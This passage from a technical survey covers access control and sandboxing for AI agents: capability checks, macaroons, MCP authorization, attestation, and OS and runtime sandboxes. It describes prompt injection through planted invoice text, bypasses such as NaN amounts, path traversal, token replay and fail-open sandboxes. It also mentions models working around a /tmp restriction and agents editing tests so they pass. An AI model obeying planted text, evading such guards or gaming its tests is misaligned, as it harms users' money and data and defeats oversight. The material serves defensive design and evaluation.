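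Mellafe Zuvic then tried to get unauthorised calls past ScopeGate. None of 48 prepared attempts succeeded, including misspelled tool names, look-alike characters in account names and strange amounts. The prepared attempts had exposed a flaw in an earlier prototype, which accepted NaN ("not a number") as an amount. Every comparison with NaN is false, so a check that refuses amounts *greater than* the limit accepts it. The spending-limit wrapper shown earlier has the same flaw if its language allows NaN. A request to pay NaN passes all its checks and turns the remaining budget into NaN, so the budget check never refuses a later request.

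In another test, a GLM-5.2 model acted as the attacker for 40 rounds and received ScopeGate's reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorised attempts. Of the other 11 calls, nine were malformed and two were harmless. ScopeGate also allowed all 10 legitimate calls.

The samples are small. If the 29 attempts were independent, a true bypass rate of almost 10% would still be compatible with none succeeding, at 95% confidence. For the 10 legitimate calls, the corresponding false-refusal rate is about 26%. The attempts weren't really independent, since one model produced them in sequence, and the prepared attempts include only tricks their author thought of. For a program this short, reading the code may be better evidence than more trials. How often the program refuses legitimate calls in practice will depend mostly on whether the operator keeps the list of payees up to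 date.

One independent researcher wrote the audit, the remedy, the tests and the separate benchmark. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a concurrent study of LangGraph and other agent software, used different methods and reached the same conclusion as the audit about the LangChain and LangGraph defaults. It didn't examine LlamaIndex or Stripe's toolkit.

### What an argument check can miss

ScopeGate, like the payment service, would allow the payment of 490 euros to an approved supplier who was owed 49. Its published algorithm also keeps no running total, so a series of such payments would pass if each came with a key. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, name limits on combined effects as one of the main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation. The spending-limit wrapper keeps a total for one payment tool, but keeping track is harder when several agents and tools can each contribute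 a little to the same harm.

The policy also has to come from outside the model's influence. Mellafe Zuvic extends this to every stage, including the preparation of the allowed list before the agent starts. If an assistant may add a supplier after reading an email that introduces one, a planted email can put the attacker's account on the list, and ScopeGate will then approve the payment. (Checks on where an argument came from can help with this, and a later section covers them.)

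Even a correct list can fail if the check and the tool interpret an argument differently. *String processing errors* (2026), a mailing-list discussion, gives the example of an agent allowed to read anything in the folder `/data`. The model requests `/data/../etc/passwd`. A check that looks only at the start of the name accepts it, but the operating system treats `..` as "go up one folder" and opens `/etc/passwd`. The checking program can avoid the mismatch by opening the file itself, through a capability that gives access only to the contents of `/data`, and passing the tool the open file instead of the name.

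## Carrying identity and authority between machines

If the operator moves the payment service to another machine, the office assistant still sends its requests through a capability with badge 7, but that capability can lead only to a local program that passes messages to the network. The kernel gives the badge to that program but does not send it to the other machine. The other machine receives network packets, which anyone along the route could have written or changed. Its kernel can attest that a message came from its own networking program, but it cannot attest to anything on the first machine. If the sender's networking program writes "badge 7" into the packet, the receiver gets unverified text, like the travel assistant's "I am 7".

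Between machines, keys, signatures and protected channels have to replace the kernel in identifying senders and carrying authority. A signature is a short value computed from a message and a secret number called a key, and it stops matching if anyone changes the message. A protected channel encrypts the traffic between two programs and detects changes to it, usually using TLS, the protocol that secures web pages. In some signature schemes the sender and the checker share one key, so the checker could also forge signatures. In public-key schemes the sender signs with a private key, and others check the signature with a public key that can't sign.

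A key is a weaker basis for identity than a badge, which the kernel holds in memory that the client can't copy from. Any program that can read a key can send it elsewhere.

### Macaroons

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, describe a token that any holder can narrow and no holder can widen. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and one signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a standard function that takes a key and a message and returns a value of fixed length. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute the value for a new message, and nobody can work back from the value to the key. Each caveat's signature uses the previous signature as its key:

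```
s0 = HMAC(K, identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, caveat 1)
s2 = HMAC(s1, caveat 2)
```

Only the payment service knows the root key *K*. The token contains the identifier, all the caveats and the *last* signature.

| Step | What happens | Signature in the new token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The payment service creates a token for account 7 and gives it to the launcher | s0 = HMAC(K, "account 7, token 5512") |
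| 2 | The launcher adds a limit and gives the result to the assistant | s1 = HMAC(s0, "amount <= 500") |
| 3 | The assistant adds a payee and gives the result to a sub-agent | s2 = HMAC(s1, "payee = stationer") |

The launcher and the assistant can add their caveats without contacting the service. When the sub-agent asks to pay the stationer 120 euros, it sends its token with the request. The service finds *K* from the identifier, recomputes the three signatures and compares the last one with the signature in the token. It then checks that the request meets both caveats.

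Suppose planted text causes the sub-agent to try to pay someone else. If the sub-agent deletes the last caveat, it has to present s1, which it never received and can't compute from s2. If it changes 500 to 5,000, the signatures no longer match. It can add a caveat that permits every payee, but the service requires every caveat to hold, so the earlier one still applies. The service treats any caveat it doesn't recognize as unmet.

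Unlike the spending-limit wrapper, a macaroon can't keep a balance, because a caveat is fixed text. If the launcher adds "total <= 2,000", the service has to keep a single running total of the payments made with all copies of the token.

A caveat can also require proof from a third party. Suppose the launcher wants an order-matching service to confirm that invoice 311 matches a purchase order. The launcher generates a new key, *R*, and puts two encrypted copies of it in the caveat. The matching service can decrypt the first copy, which comes with the condition to check. The second copy is encrypted with the token's current signature, which the payment service can recompute. The assistant sends the first copy to the matching service, which checks the order and returns a second macaroon whose signatures start from *R*. The payment service decrypts its own copy of *R* and uses it to verify the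 second macaroon, even if it has never dealt with the matching service. The client's software also combines the two macaroons' signatures before sending them, so a dishonest recipient can't reuse the proof with a different token.

Only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, because checking requires the root key, and any other program that had the key could forge tokens. Birgisson and colleagues concede that the only real advantages of macaroons over older public-key systems are efficiency and ease of adoption. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) lists an agent system called CAPMAS that selects permissions by their relevance to the task and issues them as macaroons.

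### Copied tokens, replay and late revocation

A macaroon is a bearer token, so anyone who has it can use it. Like any access token, it has to stay out of the model's context. The launcher can also add a caveat that restricts its use to one network address.

A stronger protection is to bind the token to a key. *RFC 9449* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues) specifies a way to do this for OAuth, the widely used standard that lets a person give one program access to their account at another without sharing a password. The client creates a private and a public key and proves that it has the private one when it asks for a token. The issuer ties the token to the public key. With each later request, the client signs a short statement with the private key, which a thief who has only the token can't do. The statement contains the request's method and address, the time, a number the client has never used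 before, and a hash of the token.

The thief might instead copy a whole request, including its signed statement, and send it again, which is called a replay. If the request pays 490 euros, ten successful replays cost 4,900. To prevent this, the server can refuse old statements and any recent statement whose number it has already seen. It can also require each statement to include a fresh number chosen by the server, so that nobody can prepare statements in advance.

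The signed statement doesn't cover the body of the request, which would normally contain the payee and the amount. The specification relies on TLS to protect the body. A gateway that decrypts the traffic can therefore change the amount without invalidating the signature.

Binding also does not stop an attacker who works through the legitimate client. Fett and colleagues consider malicious code that runs inside a web application and gets the application to sign requests. They think there is most likely no feasible defense at this level except keeping such code out. An agent is even easier to attack this way, because planted text can, without any code, lead the model to write a call to `pay`, which the harness then signs.

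Withdrawing a token is slower than switching off a forwarder on the same machine. A server that checks only signatures and expiry times will accept a token until it expires, even if the issuer has tried to cancel it. Suppose an attacker steals a new token and makes one 500-euro payment a minute, with no limit on the total. If the token lasts an hour, the attacker can spend 30,000 euros. A five-minute token reduces the loss to 2,500 euros, but the client then has to get a new token every five minutes and stops working if it can't reach the issuer. The server could instead check each token with the issuer, but this adds a network request and another service that must stay available. With macaroons, the payment service is both issuer and checker, so it can delete the root key for token 5512, and that token and every token derived from it will fail at the next use.

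### Acting for a person

A bank on another machine needs to know whose money the assistant may spend. Many agents log in as the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends "on-behalf-of" tokens, which name both the user who delegated authority and the agent that received it. The bank can then log which payments came from the agent. *AI Identity* (2026) attributes part of the problem to OAuth's design, arguing that developers who use OAuth unchanged either let the agent replay the user's token or give it a permanent key with overly broad permissions.

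South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, say an outside service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has the necessary permissions. In their design, the user issues a signed credential that identifies the agent, describes some of its properties, names the user and lists the permissions. When an agent books a flight, for example, they would rather have the booking service store the user's credit card and enforce a spending limit for an agent it can identify. If the user instead pasted the card number and a budget into the model's context, the limit would hold only if the model followed it.

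The credential can also list the agent's limitations. In another of their examples, a medical portal gives a physician's text-only agent all of a patient's records, including a video it can't process. The agent makes a diagnosis without the video, and the physician overlooks the standard warning that the agent didn't use all the information. If the credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have requested a human review of the video.

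A valid credential doesn't show that the user wanted a particular payment, but the bank can ask the user directly. Under the CIBA standard, the agent sends a request to the identity provider, which shows a prompt on the user's registered device. The provider issues a token only after the user approves, so planted text can cause a request but can't approve it.

Delegation gets harder to trace when the assistant passes work to another agent. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes a token made of signed blocks. The user's system signs the first block, which sets the permitted tools, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of handovers. At each handover, the agent passing on the work adds a block, signed with its own key, that names the next agent and narrows the permissions. Anyone with the public keys can check the whole chain without being able to forge it, which isn't possible with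 an ordinary macaroon.

Prakash timed the token in two live calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Creating, extending and checking it took 2.35 milliseconds of a total of about 2.7 seconds. In a security test, the software rejected all 600 attacks, but these were six kinds of attack repeated 100 times each, and repeating a fixed check adds little evidence. One kind left the required explanation of a handover empty, and an agent could pass that check by writing any text. The token's checker doesn't add up payments, so other software has to track them to enforce the spending ceiling. Prakash says the token isn't meant to prevent harmful use of permitted tools. The token also doesn't stop replays before it expires.

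### The Model Context Protocol

Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting models to tool servers. Its current rules on access are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision of 28 July 2026. Suppose the payment service is an MCP server on another machine. Slightly simplified, the harness gets access like this:

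1. It sends a request without a token. The server refuses and tells it where to find the server's authorization server, and usually which scopes it needs. A scope is a named permission such as `payments:write`.
2. The harness opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser and names the payment server as the one it wants to reach.
3. The user approves, and the browser brings back a one-time code. If the reply names its issuer, the harness checks that it is the expected one.
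4. The harness exchanges the code for an access token. It names the payment server again and proves that it is the program that began the procedure.
5. It sends the token with every request.

The authorization server issues the token, and the payment server must check that the token was meant for it. Otherwise, a dishonest tool server, such as one for notes, could take the token the assistant sent it and use it at the payment server. For the same reason, the payment server may not pass the assistant's token on to a bank but needs a separate one from the bank's authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that tying a token to one server depends on the authorization server supporting it.

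The payment server can check that a token has not expired, that its own authorization server issued it, and which scopes it includes. But a scope like `payments:write` allows any payee and any amount unless the server checks them itself. Under the core rules, the token is also a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients should now identify themselves in every request, but the client writes that information itself, so it is no more reliable than the sender's name in a message.

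Some of the rules work against least authority. If the server rejects a request because a scope is missing, the harness should request a new token with that scope and all the scopes it requested before. During a long task, the token can therefore come to permit much more than the current step needs. If the server's first refusal doesn't name any scopes, the harness should request all those the server advertises, although under the specification, that list is meant to be minimal.

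The July revision also removed sessions. A server that has to remember something between calls now gives the client a handle, which the client returns as an ordinary tool argument. The model usually writes tool arguments, so planted text might get it to write another user's handle. The server can prevent harm by checking the handle against the token. If the server accepts the handle alone, the handle becomes a password capability in the model's context.

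Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, calls the July revision "a decisive security-hardening pass". The rules are stricter for servers that use authorisation, but authorisation in MCP remains optional. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic in which none of about 2,000 MCP servers used authentication. The scan predates the revision, but a server without authentication can still comply with the revised rules.

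### What remote attestation shows

A signature shows that some program had the key, but not which one. Remote attestation can identify the program. As a machine starts, it computes hashes of the software it loads. Trusted hardware then signs those hashes, along with a fresh number from the party checking them. That party compares the hashes with those of software it has approved. Cloud operators often combine this with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects from the rest of the host. The user has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, but doesn't have to trust the company that runs the host as much.

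Attestation shows which code the machine loaded. If an attacker later exploits a flaw in that code, the hashes from startup stay the same. This limit matters even more for a language model. An operator could include the model's weights in the hashes, and the payment service could then confirm that it was dealing with the approved harness and model. But the model's requests also depend on an invoice that arrives later, so an assistant with the right hashes can still ask to pay 490 euros instead of 49.

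Attestation is more informative for a short program with fixed rules, such as the spending-limit wrapper, because someone can read its code and work out what it will refuse. This is a reason to attest the program that guards an agent and leave the agent untrusted.

### Grimlock

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grimlock*, use attestation in this way. Their design, from the game company Roblox, places each agent in its own confidential virtual machine and adds a guard in a separate one on each host. Suppose the office assistant on host A wants to reach an ordering agent on host B:

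1. The assistant opens an ordinary network connection. Small programs in the Linux kernel, written for a mechanism called eBPF, redirect the traffic to the guard on host A. The guard records which sandbox it came from.
2. The two guards set up a TLS channel. The first time they meet, each authenticates the other.
3. Before any of the assistant's data goes through, the guards derive a value from the channel's secret keys, a fresh number, the intended recipient and the permissions requested. Both ends get the same value, and any other channel gives a different one.
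4. The responding guard returns hardware-signed evidence that includes a hash of this value. A verifier checks the evidence against the operator's policy and issues a short-lived "scope token" for this channel, which states what the sender has delegated.
5. The guard on host B checks the attestation result and the token's permissions, recipient, expiry time and channel. Only then does it pass the decrypted data to the ordering agent.

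An attacker who copies the scope token can't use it on another connection, because the value from step 3 won't match. The agents never handle the token, and their developers don't have to change their code.

The guards extend the local kernel's attestation to the other machine. On host A, the system identifies the sandbox to the guard. The guard on host B relies on the first guard's report, so the trusted computing base includes both guards, the verifier, and the hardware and kernels beneath them. The eBPF programs run in the sandbox's own Linux kernel, so an agent that took control of that kernel could remove them. The agent might then reach the network directly unless something outside the sandbox blocked the other routes.

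Wu and colleagues' three-page workshop paper describes the protocol and the attackers it should resist, but it reports no attack tests or measurements of delay or processing overhead. They call the encrypted data path efficient without giving a figure. They also don't explain how the guard learns which permissions an unmodified agent is requesting when a request to open a network connection specifies only an address and a port.

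### Keeping the key away from the agent

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a trusted layer that holds the agent's private key and signs on its behalf. The agent can ask for a signature but can't read the key, so planted text can't make the model leak it. A remote registry signs each agent's identity card, which ties the key to the agent's developer, its code, its operator and the place where it runs. When two agents meet, their layers check both cards and create a session token that permits only what both cards allow. An agent that starts a sub-agent can give it only part of its own permissions, and revoking the parent's card also revokes the cards of all its descendants.

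AgentKernel is a mediation layer between agents and their models, tools and storage. It is not an operating-system kernel, despite its name, and relies on the ordinary kernel below it for isolation. Zou and colleagues allow it to run as a gateway, a companion process or a library embedded in the agent's software. If it runs as a library, code that the agent runs in the same process might be able to read the key from memory. A separate process, or the hardware enclave they offer as an option, would prevent this.

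The paper mainly presents a design, with principles, an architecture, a security argument and a comparison with other systems. Its outline includes no experiments. Revoking one card is meant to invalidate all its descendants at once, but this is easier to achieve on one machine than on several, because a remote machine has to query the registry or wait to be notified of the revocation.

Holding the key in a separate layer prevents theft but not misuse, so Zou and colleagues want the same layer to check each tool call against the agent's permissions before it goes out.

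## Where the limits are enforced around today's agents

Most agents run on Linux, macOS or Windows, where a program starts with its user's ambient authority, so confining an agent means taking most of that authority away. The limits can go in the operating system, a gateway that the agent's requests must pass through, the runtime that manages the agent, or the programming language in which the agent writes code.

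Suppose text planted in an invoice gets the assistant to write a script that reads every invoice and posts the contents to a web address. What can stop the script depends on where the check runs:

| Place | Information available to the check | What must work correctly | Main cost | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | which process opens which file or connects to which address | the kernel and the sandbox settings | coarse rules | data sent to an allowed address |
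| Gateway | each request, its text if the gateway can decrypt it, and earlier requests | the gateway, and a sandbox that leaves no other exit | more trusted code, and rules to write | actions that don't go through the gateway |
| Agent runtime | the agent, its task, the tool and its arguments | the runtime, its tools and the system beneath | tools must use the runtime's own operations | ordinary programs that bypass the runtime |
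| Language | every operation the script could perform, before it runs | the compiler and the library | agents must write in one language | other programs that the script starts |

### Capsicum, Landlock and Seatbelt

Capsicum is the closest of these three operating-system mechanisms to a true capability system. Built for FreeBSD, a Unix-like system, it turns ordinary file descriptors into capabilities. A program opens what it needs, or gets it from a launcher, and then calls `cap_enter`. After that, the kernel refuses any request that looks something up in a list shared by the whole machine, such as a request to open a file by its absolute path. The program can't leave this mode, and neither can any program it starts. It can still use its descriptors, each of which has its own set of rights. A descriptor for the invoice folder might let the assistant's script read files inside that folder,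 but not write to them or use `..` to reach files outside it.

In this mode, `cat` can still copy a file because the shell has already opened both files, but `cp` can't because it has only their names. Most of the tools a coding agent runs are like `cp`. According to MIT's lecture notes *Capabilities and other protection mechanisms*, isolating whole processes works well when a program forms a natural unit, but otherwise developers may have to restructure the program.

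Landlock, part of the Linux kernel, lets such tools keep using names. A launcher gives the kernel a list of folders and the operations allowed in each, then starts the tool. The kernel applies the list to the tool and everything the tool starts. Any of these programs can add restrictions, but none can remove them, and the launcher doesn't need administrator rights. Landlock covers only some kinds of access. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) reports that it began with files, later added rules for TCP ports (TCP carries most web traffic), and by Linux 6.12 could also restrict signals and some messages between local programs. A rule that allows connections to port 443 for secure web pages allows them to every web server, including an attacker's.

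Sandboxes therefore often combine Landlock with seccomp, which filters system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. A seccomp filter can block all network calls, but it can't allow only certain file names or network addresses. A system call usually contains just the memory location of the name or address, and the filter can't read that memory.

Seatbelt does a similar job on macOS. A launcher supplies a profile of allowed operations, and the kernel enforces it on the program and its children. Apple has published little about how to write these profiles. Willison (2025) called `sandbox-exec`, the command that applies a profile, "grossly under-documented" after finding that OpenAI's coding agent relied on it. Profiles also tend to be broad, because an ordinary program includes so much library code that few people can tell exactly which operations the program needs.

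Landlock and Seatbelt resemble capabilities in that they limit a running program instead of a user account. But the program still has ambient authority within those limits, because it names a file and the kernel checks the name. It can therefore be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The macOS Open dialog comes closer to capabilities. When the user of an app under Apple's App Sandbox policy picks a file there, that choice both identifies the file and gives the app access to it.

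### The defaults in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs its harness on a developer's computer and its model in the cloud. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes the default limits on commands that the model asks the harness to run. These commands can read files almost anywhere but write only in the workspace, the folder where the user started Codex. They have no internet access unless the user turns it on. According to Wiesen, Codex enforces these limits with Seatbelt on macOS. On Linux, it uses seccomp or bubblewrap, a tool that gives a program its own view of the file system. In late 2025, Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* found that Codex used Landlock and seccomp on Linux.

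OpenAI chose these defaults as a compromise. Before Codex had a Windows sandbox, users there either approved nearly every command, including harmless reads, or let Codex run everything unchecked. Narrower defaults would have been hard to set, because Codex runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever else the model decides it needs. Wiesen rejected Windows' own AppContainer for this reason. He describes it as capability-based and suited to apps that know in advance exactly what they need. (AppContainer's "capabilities" are permissions that an app declares, not references in the sense used here.)

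With broad read access, the network block is the main protection for secrets. A command can read the user's tax records but can't send them anywhere itself. However, its output goes to the model in the cloud, so printing a tax return sends it to OpenAI even with the network off. If the user then turns the network on to install a package, a command can send the return to anyone. An operator who wants to allow network access should first restrict what commands can read.

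The Windows version also shows that a simple limit can take a lot of work to enforce in a system based on accounts. In an early prototype, Codex set environment variables that pointed network programs to a dead address. Wiesen calls this "advisory", because a program could ignore the variables and connect directly. Windows Firewall could block a user or a particular program file, but not just one restricted run of `python.exe`. OpenAI therefore made Codex run commands under one of two extra local accounts, one of which has a firewall rule that blocks outgoing traffic. Setting this up requires administrator rights.

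The prototype also blocked writes to a few folders inside the workspace, including `.git`. Git can later run scripts stored in that folder, outside the sandbox. The section on permitted actions covers this kind of harm.

### What an operating-system sandbox costs

Wang and Zheng built Sandlock for agents that run many short commands on a developer's machine. Sandlock uses Landlock and seccomp to enforce fixed rules, such as which folders a command may read. It adds a supervisor, a separate program that the kernel can query, for decisions that depend on what the command does.

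For example, suppose a command may connect only to a bank's server. When it tries to connect, the kernel pauses the call and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. If the supervisor approved the original call instead, the kernel would read the address from the command's memory again, and another thread could have changed it after the check.

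The measurements come from one workstation running Linux 6.18. Docker, a popular system for running programs in containers, is the comparison:

| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a trivial command | about 1 ms | about 6 ms | about 260 ms |
| Writes per second to Redis, a database | 75,500 | 75,200 | about 57,000 |
| Sending a small network message and getting a reply | 20 µs | 55 µs with the supervisor | 19 µs |

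For an agent that runs 50 commands a minute, Sandlock's startup would take about a quarter of a second per minute, compared with 13 seconds if the agent started a Docker container for each command. Sandlock also adds 35 microseconds to each network exchange, which hardly matters when a call to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second. When the rules restrict only TCP ports, Landlock handles them without the supervisor, so messages are not delayed.

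Wang and Zheng also tested ten cases in which Sandlock should allow or refuse an action, such as reading a file outside the permitted folders, and it followed the rules in all ten. This shows that the rules work in ordinary use, but it is little evidence of how Sandlock would hold up against an attacker who looks for flaws in Sandlock itself. Its protection depends on the Linux kernel, the supervisor and the agent's harness being trustworthy. It is not designed to stop attacks that use kernel flaws or side channels, and Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine with its own kernel when several hostile parties share a computer.

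Sandlock can also connect separately confined programs with a pipe. One program could read the invoices without network access and pass only supplier names to another that has network access but can't open the invoice folder. The kernel enforces each program's file and network limits but doesn't check what goes through the pipe, so invoice data can leak through it just as it could through the notes file.

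Landlock may be missing from a machine, even one with a recent kernel. According to the documentation of a Go package on pkg.go.dev, the development container for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has Linux 6.18 but no working Landlock. The documentation also warns that a library's "best effort" option reports success on a kernel without Landlock but enforces nothing. Sandlock, by contrast, does not start if the kernel lacks the features it needs.

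### A gateway that holds the keys

An operating-system rule can limit a script to the payment service's address, but it can't distinguish one payment from another. A gateway reads each request, so it can distinguish between them. It can also keep the user's access keys away from the agent.

Help Net Security's *Nono* describes an open-source sandbox that keeps real credentials from individual tools. Nono restricts the agent with Landlock or Seatbelt and gives a tool a "phantom" credential. When the tool makes a request with the phantom, Nono sends the request through a trusted proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy gets the real key from a password manager or the system's keychain and adds it only to requests for an approved service.

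If a script sends all its settings to an attacker, the attacker gets only the phantom, which is useless outside that sandbox. As with AgentKernel, this prevents theft of the key but not its misuse.

Strands Box, from Amazon Web Services, checks most of what an agent does. It is in developer preview and runs only on Macs with Apple silicon. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, Seatbelt blocks other routes, so the agent's actions have to go through one of four checkpoints: a shell interpreter, a Python interpreter, a broker for MCP servers or a network gateway. All four use the same policy engine, which blocks any action that no rule permits. The network gateway also replaces placeholder keys with real ones.

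The rules are in Dogwood, a language that AWS released in August 2026. A Dogwood rule can refer to the agent's past actions and their outcomes, and all four checkpoints record events in one history. Suppose a rule allows web requests only until the agent has read something from the invoice folder:

| Step | Action | Checkpoint | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A shell command sends a web request for exchange rates | network gateway | allow |
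| 2 | A Python script reads an invoice | Python interpreter | allow and record |
| 3 | A shell command posts text to a web address | network gateway | refuse |

A check that looks at one call at a time, as ScopeGate's does, couldn't apply this rule because it would have no record of step 2 when it reached step 3. A record of earlier calls also makes it possible to limit totals. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who wrote about the design, gives the example of a $100 daily cap on a payment service. Another of his rules lets an agent publish code only after its tests pass, though an agent that can edit the tests can make them pass.

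The history records actions but doesn't track where data goes, so after step 2 the rule also refuses another harmless request for exchange rates. Strands Box lets the operator grant access to some files directly in a settings file, and reads of those files bypass the policy engine. An operator who grants access to the invoice folder this way accidentally keeps step 2 out of the history, and the rule then allows step 3. InfoQ (2026) adds that Dogwood's policies are useless without an event log the operator can trust, and that the log itself contains sensitive data.

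Strands Box also has more code to trust than a plain sandbox, including two interpreters and the software that intercepts network protocols. Help Net Security quotes Brooker as conceding that "more code means more opportunity for bugs", and a bug here could let an action bypass the policy. AWS wrote the code in Rust and tested it extensively, but it is much harder to check completely than the small reference monitor that Anderson's panel wanted. For an operator who only needs a spending limit, the short wrapper from earlier is easier to verify. Strands Box makes more sense for an agent that uses many tools and may cause harm through a combination of actions.

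### When the sandbox doesn't start

A gateway doesn't protect anything if the agent can bypass it. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes such a case. GitLab, a software development platform, runs its agents' jobs inside Anthropic Sandbox Runtime, which limits their access to files and checks network requests against a list of approved domains. If the sandbox software is missing or can't start, the job by default runs without those limits and can reach any address that its host machine can reach. GitLab writes a warning to the job's log, but the agent may send data out before anyone fixes the problem.

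An administrator can require the sandbox, so that a job fails rather than running without it. GitLab acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee isolation when a project supplies its own software image or setup script. The requirement only checks for a command named `srt`, and the project controls which program has that name.

The setup script is also a risk because it runs outside the sandbox, with access tokens belonging to whoever started the job, according to GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution*. Someone who can edit the configuration file can therefore run commands with a colleague's authority when the colleague starts an agent. GitLab recommends requiring approval for changes to that file. By contrast, GitLab's *Agent tool governance* specifies that the agent gets no tools if the tool rules fail to load, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of denying by default.

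Agents' habits can also create pressure to loosen the rules. GitLab's sandbox originally let agents write to only one subfolder of `/tmp`, the usual place for temporary files. GitLab's *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* proposed opening the whole folder because language models had learned to use it and worked around the restriction in fragile ways. GitLab's current documentation lists all of `/tmp` as writable.

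Giving an agent access to `/tmp` probably adds little risk, but even a short list of allowed network domains can permit a lot. GitLab offers a list of recommended domains for downloading software that includes every storage area on Amazon's S3 service, including any that an attacker rents. GitLab leaves the list off by default and warns that agents could use it to send data out.

### Tools an agent can see and actions it may take

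Some agents extend themselves while they run by loading packaged instructions, writing new tools or starting sub-agents. If having a tool were enough to authorize an action, an agent could increase its authority by writing another tool. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that separates the tools a model can see from the actions the runtime will carry out.

Suppose the invoice assistant writes itself a tool called `email_supplier`. The runtime can add it to the model's list of tools. When the model calls it, the tool's code has to ask the runtime to send the email, and the runtime makes these checks:

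```
carry out the request only if:
    the agent's process is still active
    and one of its capabilities covers the request
    and the request is within the limits set for the task
    and a fixed policy or a person approves it
    and enough of the budget remains
    and it uses one of the runtime's own typed operations
```

The assistant has no capability for sending email, so the request fails. A person's approval can't replace the missing capability, and neither can an old log entry showing that somebody approved a similar request. For data that leaves the system, the runtime also checks labels recording how secret the data is and how much its source is trusted.

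Zhang uses "capability" to mean a record that names a holder, a resource and a set of rights, and includes an instruction to allow, ask or deny. For a file, the agent supplies a path and the runtime looks for a matching record. Such a record is closer to a row of Lampson's matrix than to an unforgeable reference. The agent can't forge the record because the runtime keeps it. But an agent with records for two clients' folders can still be a confused deputy, unless the limits for the current task exclude one of the folders.

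A runtime can also handle failures that a kernel sandbox doesn't. If the computer crashes just after the assistant sends a payment request, Agent libOS can't determine on restart whether the payment went through, so it marks the outcome as unknown. It may request a receipt from the payment service if someone has set up a way to do so, but it doesn't resend the payment request, since that could result in paying twice.

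In the main evaluation, Agent libOS completed all 33 tasks and passed their safety checks. Zhang reports unauthorised effects in 0 of 119 cases and false denials in 0 of 119. A separate evaluation with a real language model included 12 workflow runs, all safe and successful. Zhang presents these results as specific to the tested setup, not as general rates. That caution is right because these tests, like ScopeGate's, were the author's own. The false-denial figure is still useful, because a runtime that refused every action would also have no unauthorised effects.

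Zhang also states that Agent libOS is not a kernel-grade sandbox. It trusts the Python interpreter, its database and the underlying operating system, and it can check only requests that go through it. For instance, an MCP server started on the same machine runs as an ordinary program under the host's account. If the server opens the mailbox directly, the runtime receives no request to check. An operating-system sandbox around the server would block that access.

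### Programs whose types list their capabilities

The checks described so far happen while an agent is acting. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does much of the checking before the agent's code runs. The agent writes short Scala programs instead of calling tools one at a time. The compiler works out which capabilities each piece of code could use and records them in the code's type, which it uses to decide where a value or function may appear.

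In their system, TACIT, reading a secret file returns the text inside a container called `Classified`. The agent's code can't take the text out, but it can pass a function to the container's `map` operation, which applies the function to the text and puts the result in a new container. In the following example, `report` is a capability to write to an ordinary file:

```
val invoice: Classified[String] = readClassified("invoice.txt")

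// accepted
invoice.map(text => text.toUpperCase)

// rejected
invoice.map(text => { report.write(text); text })
```

Both functions take and return text. The one that converts text to uppercase uses no capability, so its type is `String -> String`. The other also writes the text to `report`, so the compiler gives it the type `String ->{report} String`, where the braces list the capabilities it might use. Since `map` accepts only functions that list no capabilities, the compiler rejects the program before it runs. It would do so even if the function wrote to `report` only under a condition that was never met.

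This works only if code can't hide a capability from the compiler. TACIT therefore bans the Scala features that would let code do so, such as unchecked type conversions and reflection, which lets a program inspect and call code at run time. Some checks still happen at run time. For example, the types show that a function uses a file-system capability, but the library has to check whether a particular path is inside the permitted folder.

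An agent often needs to do more with an invoice than make simple text changes such as capitalization. TACIT can send the contents of a `Classified` container to a separate trusted model on the user's machine, which returns its answer in another container. If the agent prints the answer, the user sees the text, but the cloud model gets only asterisks. The cloud model can organize work on invoices it never reads, and the user has to trust only the local model with their contents. Text planted in an invoice could still make the local model write a false summary, but that model has no tools and its answer stays in the container.

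### Leakage and performance with typed code

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secret keys and documents. For each model, they ran 120 trials that combined an ordinary task with planted text, and 11 in which the user's own request tried to extract secrets. They repeated all of them with the secrets as plain text, outside the containers. The table gives the number of trials in which a secret appeared in the agent's output:

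| Model | Planted text, plain secrets | Malicious request, plain secrets | All trials, `Classified` secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 120 | 2 of 11 | 0 of 131 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 3 of 120 | 8 of 11 | 0 of 131 |

The planted text rarely worked even without protection, so those trials were not a hard test of the types. The malicious requests were more informative because they leaked plain secrets in 10 of 22 trials but leaked no `Classified` ones. The compiler applies the same rule whichever model wrote the program, which is a better reason than the trials to expect the result to hold for other models. The trials mainly check that the implementation has no obvious hole. In a separate test on AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection attacks on agents for banking, office work, chat and travel, TACIT blocked every attack except one.

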